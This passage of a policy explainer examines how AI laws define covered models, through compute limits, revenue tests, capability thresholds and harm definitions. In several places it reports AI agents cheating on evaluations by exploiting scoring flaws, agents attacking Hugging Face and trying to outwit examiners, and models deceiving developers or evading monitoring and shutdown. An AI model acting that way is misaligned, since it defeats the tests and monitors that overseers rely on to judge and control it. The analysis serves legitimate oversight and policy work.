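| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
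| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | Above 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | Not binding | Above 10^23, as an indicator | None |

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to notify the government when they planned to train a model above the limit and to share the results of their safety tests. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 limit but mainly requires companies to publish and report information.

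Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, before it has finished or sold the model. Illinois followed California's design. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that SB 315 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model and adds heavier duties, including a yearly independent audit, for those with revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same two tests.

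New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this spending threshold with California's revenue test. The Act does not cover companies that only build on other developers' models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) includes among them companies that reach a model through an online service.

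The EU has two limits because it puts some duties on all general-purpose models and stricter ones on models with "systemic risk". The lower limit helps developers tell whether a model is general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that 10^23 operations is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure, slightly more than Meta used for a model 400 times its size. The draft guidelines had set the lower limit at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields.

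All of these laws still rely partly on verbal definitions. SB 53's compute threshold applies only to a "foundation model", one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. This definition is vague, but it causes little trouble at present because nearly every model trained with more than 10^26 operations is obviously general-purpose. The wording would matter more if a company trained a model that large only to forecast the weather.

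### Which operations count

The formula covers pre-training, but developers now do a great deal of computing afterwards. California's total includes the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model.

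Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to capability is based on pre-training compute, that later stages use little compute by comparison, and that it's impractical to measure again every time someone fine-tunes a model. Whether later stages count can decide whether the law applies. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 afterwards, the total of 1.05 × 10^26 would be over California's limit, but the pre-training alone would be under it.

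Their point about size was stronger in 2024. They put fine-tuning at around 1 percent of pre-training compute, and about 14 percent in the largest known case. A year later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported estimates that post-training made up 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow.

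Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions a law would have to settle. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and someone has to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If a model kept learning after its release, its everyday use might all count as training. A developer might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a successor that stays below the limit, which raises the question of whether the successor should be covered because the original was. They think each question can be answered, but that states could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another.

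Most of these measurement problems matter less than they seem to. Heim and Koessler point out that the compute of leading models grows about fourfold a year, so the exact method of measurement isn't critical. A dispute over 10 percent of the total only affects models within about 10 percent of the limit. But more careful counting won't answer the question about successors, which concerns the self-improvement that many supporters of oversight fear most.

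The EU also uses compute to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Hardly any customer will use that much. Fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the original compute, so a company could train away a model's safeguards and stay far below the one-third threshold. A regulator could still step in, because the guidelines call the one-third rule indicative and, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission will assess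 the significance of a change case by case.

### How a fixed limit ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. The time until it has fallen tenfold is then:

t = ln 10 / ln r

If r is 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years, and if r is 6, in about 1.3 years. A capability that took 10^26 operations in December 2026 would therefore take 10^25 by January 2029 at the slower rate, or by spring 2028 at the faster one. A developer could then build the equivalent of a model that American states now regulate while using only a tenth of the compute that triggers their laws. If a model was just over the limit, a developer could build its equivalent under the limit almost immediately.

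Meanwhile, developers are using more computing power to train their models. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training run becomes ten times larger in about 1.7 years, so a limit that once separated the most advanced models from the rest soon covers many ordinary ones as well. The same limit also misses strong models as better methods reduce the computing power needed to train them.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast the number of models above such thresholds will grow. In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. To forecast the rest of the decade, they assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They then divided the share used for training among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028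 was 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, with wide 90 percent intervals of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148 respectively.

The number of regulated models may differ from these counts. Some models may never be offered in Europe or the United States, and image generators may not qualify as general-purpose. But the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so it probably undercounts smaller ones.

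More recent reports are consistent with this. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. In July, Crowell & Moring counted only a "handful" above 10^26, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI in The Stack, the EU's lower limit of 10^23 already covered at least 201 models, and perhaps 126 more, when it appeared.

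The number of companies is much smaller. The think tank Brookings estimated that SB 53 would cover five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also said that no existing model reached 10^26 and that the limit was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The second claim can't be right, since Llama 3.1 405B was already within a factor of three of the limit in 2024.

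People who agree that a limit is out of date may still disagree about which way to move it. Heim and Koessler would count more efficient training as a reason to lower the limit. They see reasons to raise it if models above it turn out to be fairly harmless, if society's defences improve, or if the rules start to burden companies with few resources. France and Germany wanted the EU's limit raised to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission, which can change the number itself, still had not committed to doing so.

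Kumar and Manning also tested a limit that rises with the largest training run. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, because a competitor might finish a much larger one first. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to prefer tests that a developer can apply before training. A moving limit would also stop covering a model once much larger ones had been trained, even if the model was as dangerous as before. That may be acceptable for a rule about unknown risks at the frontier, but it makes little sense for a rule about help with making biological weapons.

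### What the number leaves out

In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it gets more time, and therefore more computing, for each answer, but this computing doesn't count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly below SB 1047's limit.

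In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the EU's Act, Biden's order and Britain's emerging code covers computation at the time of use. He gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if a model answers in one go, but might take only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer. Legislators could add a second limit for use, but it would be much harder to apply, because use is spread across a huge number of customers' requests, while training is one large job whose operations can be totalled. Monitoring those requests would also intrude on privacy in a way that counting training operations doesn't.

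Distillation leaves an even bigger gap. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens of training text for a student model with 8 billion parameters. Writing the text takes two operations per parameter for each token, or about 8 × 10^23. Training the student takes another 5 × 10^22. Even if regulators count the synthetic data, as the EU's recital suggests, the total is less than a tenth of the EU's limit for systemic risk. The student would be weaker than its teacher, but it would have benefited from the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher, which aren't counted in its own total. To address this, New York's original Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. California has no explicit rule of this kind, according to JD Supra.

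Post-training can also add far more capability than its share of the operations suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The upper end of that range exceeds the American limit, although the model's actual training compute is well below it.

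GPT-5, released in August 2025, was generally more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but it probably took less compute to train because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. OpenAI hasn't published either figure, but if estimates are right, a limit set between the two would have covered the weaker model and not the stronger one. Under SB 53, even a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations only has to cover the models above that limit in its published safety framework and pre-release reports.

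The count also measures each model separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one big model just because each took less compute to train. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that many cooperating agents can be dangerous as a group, though those agents ran on some of OpenAI's most advanced models.

### The defence: a first filter

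Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk, but defend it as an *initial filter*, a simple test that picks out models for closer examination. A company above the limit would notify the regulator and evaluate its model, and the results would determine which precautions it had to take. On this view, it matters little if the filter picks up some harmless models, since evaluation should show that they are harmless. Other measures, such as tested capabilities or the number of users, may track danger better, but nobody can know them before training.

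The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that much depends on how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant problems but overlooks the purpose of the thresholds and misdescribes the regulations that use them.

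Hooker's argument seems decisive against any law that treats models below the limit as safe. It is weaker against a law that uses the limit only to decide who has to run tests. But such a law can still miss a dangerous model below the limit, and careful testing of the models above it will not correct that. Heim and Koessler think other regulation can partly deal with the missed models. That was easier to believe before o1, when models below the limit were mostly weaker.

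The EU's Act partly addresses this problem. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only *presumed* to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the limit as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but it has to know about the model first. A developer that trains a very capable model with 8 × 10^24 operations and uses it only in-house is not obliged by the limit to notify anyone. American states have no similar power to add individual models. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

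Ansari, despite his criticisms, also thinks compute thresholds are a useful first screen. The disagreement is therefore less about whether to count training operations than about what else a law needs.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of using models as the trigger. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. American regulators therefore supervise many financial institutions as a whole. Drugs can be approved one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

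This would solve several of the problems with counting operations. OpenAI would be covered whether its newest model took more or less compute than the last one, and whether the gains came from pre-training, post-training or longer reasoning. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company would report regularly on all its models. The regulator could also look at dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems or a foreign government that steals a valuable training method. Legislators would also have to revise the trigger less often, because the nature and spending of the leading companies tend to change more slowly than their models do.

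The proposal still needs to define which research counts towards the $1 billion, and its sample clause uses the kind of wording that the number was supposed to avoid. The clause covers work meant to produce models with adaptability or reasoning comparable to "typical human cognition". A company could claim that its billion-dollar programme was aimed at writing software, not general reasoning. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and suggest that a law could count spending on compute instead. That would be easier to audit, but someone would still have to separate spending on AI development from the rest of a large technology company's computing bill.

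Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion by one of a few famous laboratories would be obvious. SB 53 addresses this tactic by counting the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together.

Revenue is a worse measure than spending for this purpose. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model using more than 10^26 operations and sell nothing. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer and would have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't be a *large* one, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Yet a company with no customers keeps its models in-house, where outsiders can see least. The heavier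 duties would also reach a fast-growing company late, because they depend on its revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 1047's cost test would have had a different effect. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a model would have needed increasingly more operations to meet both conditions. This would have kept cheaper models out of the category as prices fell. But the test would not have accounted for more efficient training, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less money and less compute.

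If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, many of the developers will fall below any high threshold for spending or revenue. This is the most serious gap in regulating by company, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to it. They think supervising the largest companies would still be necessary, because the newest risks would appear there first, but it would not be enough.

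In California, New York and Illinois, the heavier duties apply only to a company that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations and also has enough revenue. This partly answers the complaint that regulation protects the big companies, but a developer that falls short on either test escapes those duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a legislature could make meeting either test enough. A law for companies that have either trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent $1 billion in a year would cover a laboratory without revenue and a rich developer whose models needed little training compute. It still wouldn't cover a small firm that distilled a dangerous model for $6 million. New York's original rule on distilled models would have covered that model, but the firm wouldn't have counted as a large developer because it had not spent $100 million.

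## Can a law name the dangerous capability instead?

A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which extra duties begin. Because it depends on what a model can do, it could cover a cheaply distilled model that limits on compute, spending and revenue all miss. The 22 political leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September mentioned such thresholds but specified none. Anyone who does specify one has to decide what to measure and who should measure it, and developers will have strong reasons to dispute the result.

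### Thresholds the companies set for themselves

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rank dangerous abilities as High or Critical and decide which safeguards a model needs. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

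On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical threshold, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later it still began releasing Astra, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

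If a law used the same definition, a developer could dispute how many systems are "many" and how well defended they have to be. The evidence would also be awkward to collect, because testers can't lawfully attack a real bank to find out whether a model can break into one. They usually build imitations instead, and the developer could object that these are easier to break into.

OpenAI applied controls in August without waiting for proof. A law could do the same by requiring the developer to show that a model is below the threshold, instead of requiring the regulator to show that it is above. This would be a strict requirement, because it is very hard to prove that a model can't do something.

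Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. METR's estimate that the pace of the company's progress had roughly doubled in a year might seem to meet this test, but Anthropic could reply that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, that the gain hasn't lasted long enough, or that some of it didn't come from AI. It could also dispute the baseline. If each year's pace is compared with the year before, a company whose research sped up by 50% every year would never reach the threshold, even though it would be working more than five times as fast after four years.

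### Three results for one model

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the model. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

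Here h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on about 91 percent of one-hour tasks and 9 percent of hundred-hour tasks.

In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The difference came from how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to get the marks without doing the task.

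Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks of about 60 hours each. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the testers discard those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below one half, so how the testers score the three cheating attempts determines whether 60-hour tasks are beyond the model's horizon.

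If a law imposed duties on models with a horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold on one figure and far above it on the other two. OpenAI could defend the lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure, by saying that a model that cheats hasn't done the work, and a customer would agree. But a regulator has more reason to worry about a model that outwits its examiners, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do, and this way of scoring makes a model look safer the more it cheats. A safety law should therefore treat successful cheating as evidence of ability, or at least as grounds for a closer examination, and it should settle this before anyone knows a particular model's score.

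METR said its June figures were not robust. In May it had said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures exceed that limit. A regulator who wanted a 40-hour threshold would first need many longer tasks, and would have to pay skilled people to spend a week or more on each to find out how long it takes.

### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The 26 percent figure is for August and covers work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

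The word "leads" is hard to apply. Suppose a researcher asks Claude why a training run keeps failing. Claude suggests five causes, the researcher rejects two, and Claude tests the others and writes the fix. One rater could say Claude led the work because it found the answer, while another could say the researcher led it because she chose the problem and narrowed the search. The percentage also depends on whether the company counts tasks, working hours or computing power, since Claude might lead many small jobs but few important ones.

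Claude is also the rater, and it may overrate or underrate its own contribution. If the company switched to a newer model between February and August, the change of rater could account for part of the increase. Independent evaluators could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks and by having one model rate the work from both months. The increase from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to dismiss, but without such checks outsiders can't tell how much of it is real.

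The 26 percent figure is also hard to compare with Anthropic's twofold threshold. If AI does a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as before, and the tasks have to follow one another, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is 0.26, the project becomes only about 1.35 times as fast even if AI does that share of the work instantly. To double the project's speed, AI would have to speed up at least half of the work. METR's estimate of the speedup is already close to twofold. Both measurements can be right, because Claude also helps with research it doesn't lead. But a law that imposed duties once AI led half of a company's research might do so much later than one based on the speed of progress.

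Making a legal duty depend on such a percentage also changes the company's incentives. A company that is selling shares may benefit from saying that its model does a lot of the research, but if a high figure meant a government limit, it would benefit from finding that people still led most of it. Anthropic has published the figure voluntarily so far, and a regulator shouldn't expect the same candour if it could use the figure to stop a project.

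### Definitions based on the harm

Legislators can instead define a danger by the damage it might do. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, took this approach. According to the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable, material risk" that a frontier model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

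- The model gives help "not otherwise publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would constitute murder, assault, extortion or theft.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This is much better than a definition of intelligence because deaths and dollars mean the same thing whether or not people think the model has a mind. But a regulator who wants to act before an incident has to estimate the probability of harm, and the definition sets no threshold for it. A developer could accept that its model might help someone make a weapon and still argue that the risk wasn't "material". Evaluators could test the condition about public availability by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, then comparing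 how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. But the developer could dispute the choice of volunteers or stand-in.

The July bill doesn't prescribe a testing method. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. This arrangement keeps the tests up to date, but two licensed verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model, and companies would probably prefer the more lenient verifier.

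The government's strongest power in the bill would come late. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development only if a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems earlier. The draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and also required the danger to be imminent. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. Involving a judge is a sensible protection against arbitrary orders, but the requirement of imminent danger is poorly suited to a model whose dangerous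 abilities may go unused for months before someone copies its weights.

An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June covers AI's potential to "substantially facilitate" the development of such weapons or to disrupt critical infrastructure, without using any figures. It covers this potential even while a company is still developing or testing the model. A regulator could more easily apply it early, because nobody has to predict 50 casualties. But without a figure, developers would have more room to argue about what "substantially" means.

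### Would these definitions have covered the July attack?

The attack on Hugging Face did little damage and fell far short of the FRONTIER Act's figures for a catastrophe. A company assessing the model beforehand might also have judged a billion-dollar attack too unlikely to report. But the July bill, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, has a separate category of "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model regardless of the damage and would probably cover the attack.

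The same category includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The exception is reasonable, because researchers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But OpenAI's evaluation encouraged the agents to hack, which isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI. If the company had claimed the exception, the dispute would have been about what the test was designed to elicit, and the company's own documents would largely have settled that.

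The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, is a worse fit. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, but only for systems offered to others, and only if the incident happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill seems to exclude the event that prompted it.

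Another bill would give the testing to a government agency. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a covered model for dangerous cyber and weapons abilities before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Because the review is required only before release, a model that stayed inside the company would never need one.

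### Recursive self-improvement

On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. The bill text had not been published by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, so developers could not yet read the wording that would bind them.

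The new category will be difficult to draft because a company can use self-improvement to train a much better model without injuring anyone. If the final bill still requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the regulator will have to predict harm from a model that doesn't exist yet. Without that threshold, the category will apply to the research itself, and legislators will have to define which research counts.

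The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as an outline, so it too lacks statutory definitions that a court could apply. Any bill that hasn't passed by January will expire with this Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both houses. The sponsors will have a chance to reword their proposals in the new Congress.

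California may legislate sooner. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts, including a power to "cap" recursive self-improvement. His announcement, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which an AI model "can design its own successor without human input". Other writers use the term differently. Hashim and colleagues use it for the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, calls it full recursive self-improvement when AIs do essentially all of the work. Amodei applies the term to today's research.

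The differences matter for three hypothetical laboratories. In the first, people choose the research questions and AI writes most of the code. In the second, AI does everything, but one researcher reads and approves the final plan. In the third, AI works alone.

| Wording | People choose the questions | One person approves | AI works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Covered | Covered | Covered |
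| Wiblin | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hashim and colleagues | Probably not covered | Disputed | Covered if the successor is more powerful |
| Random Lengths News | Probably not covered | Disputed | Covered |

If the law used the wording in the governor's announcement, a laboratory might try to escape it by hiring someone to click "approve". But the word "can" covers whatever the model is able to do, even if the company doesn't let it, so the state could argue that the model would have designed the same successor without the click. To prove this, evaluators might have to let the model try, which is what the cap is meant to prevent.

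The panel's more practical idea is to measure computing power. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin interprets the cap as a limit on the computing power a company can devote to having AIs do AI research. An auditor could then check records of what the company's chips were doing, without having to decide who "led" the research.

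But the auditor would still need to know which computing counts toward the cap. Suppose AI agents use 2 percent of a company's chips to plan experiments and write code, and the experiments they launch use another 40 percent. The company could report 2 percent, while the state might count 42. The state should probably include the experiments, because much of the research happens in them, but then the cap would also restrict experiments that people planned and only asked an agent to start. The company could also classify work on its training software as ordinary maintenance.

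The panel also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, such as when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A shutdown order is easier to justify than a cap on research because officials can look at what the system is doing at the time. But they would still have to decide when a problem becomes an emergency, and much of their information would come from the company.

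The panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. This recommendation deserves more attention than the shutdown power, because applying any capability threshold requires someone to judge the test results.

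None of this was law by early December. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with legislators from January to implement the recommendations.

### What a ban on superintelligence would ban

The statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence but define it with a much lower threshold. According to the bill's summary, quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), an AI system would qualify if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily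 modify it to reach that level.

A machine that is better than every human scientist but worse than most people at judging a joke might fall outside the Institute's definition, depending on how strictly a court reads "essentially all". The bill's summary is broader and counts a machine as superintelligent if it is as good as people at many things. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet that test. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person, an expert or the best person alive, and this choice could decide most cases.

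The uncertainty is serious because even experts would be guessing at what the law forbids, while individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face dissolution. The bill also covers systems able to overthrow governments or subvert shutdown commands. Testers can at least check whether a model resists shutdown by telling it to stop and seeing whether it does. Casar gave the simplest version of a capability-based rule in November, calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). His wording makes the danger clear, but by the time a system fails a test of control, it may be too late to prevent that danger.

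In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a draft international agreement that defines superintelligence by whether an AI could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that. Instead of relying on such a test, the draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 40 times that many.

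The draft's verbal definition explains why the ban exists, and its compute limit determines what the ban covers. This is the most enforceable of the three approaches, but it gives up much of the advantage of a capability threshold. It would forbid many harmless models, and it would become outdated like any other compute limit.

### OpenAI's measure of how far AI exceeds people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, could be beyond human control if people can't understand it. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and as people became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

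The company proposed to set the thresholds with *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If there are N tokens and the probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

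perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

This measure has advantages for a regulator because it takes little computation, covers every subject people write about and doesn't run out of hard questions as quickly as an exam does. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures.

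But laboratories could easily dispute a comparison, because perplexity depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving the whole passage a probability of 1 in 65,536. The model that splits it into eight tokens has a perplexity of 4, while the one that splits it into four longer tokens has a perplexity of 16. Evaluators can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also have to keep the passage secret, because a model trained on it can predict it from memory.

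Other faults are harder to correct. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common measures of progress in an essay on 22 November. He has accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could keep a model's perplexity just above the limit and still make the model far more useful by giving it time to reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them from internal code.

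Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. By this standard, models that nobody considers hard to control have been ahead of people for years. Perplexity may rank models against each other, but deciding which rank is too high requires other evidence.

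Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is closer to what matters, and evaluators could test it by telling a model to attempt a forbidden task in secret and counting how often the monitors notice. The result would depend on the monitors as well as the model, so a company could pass by improving its monitoring, which a safety rule should encourage. OpenAI could dispute whether the tasks were realistic, but that is a better argument than one about whether a model is superintelligent.

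Diario TI notes that the memo does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it. The memo relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei's proposal relies on law.

### Does the meaning still shift?

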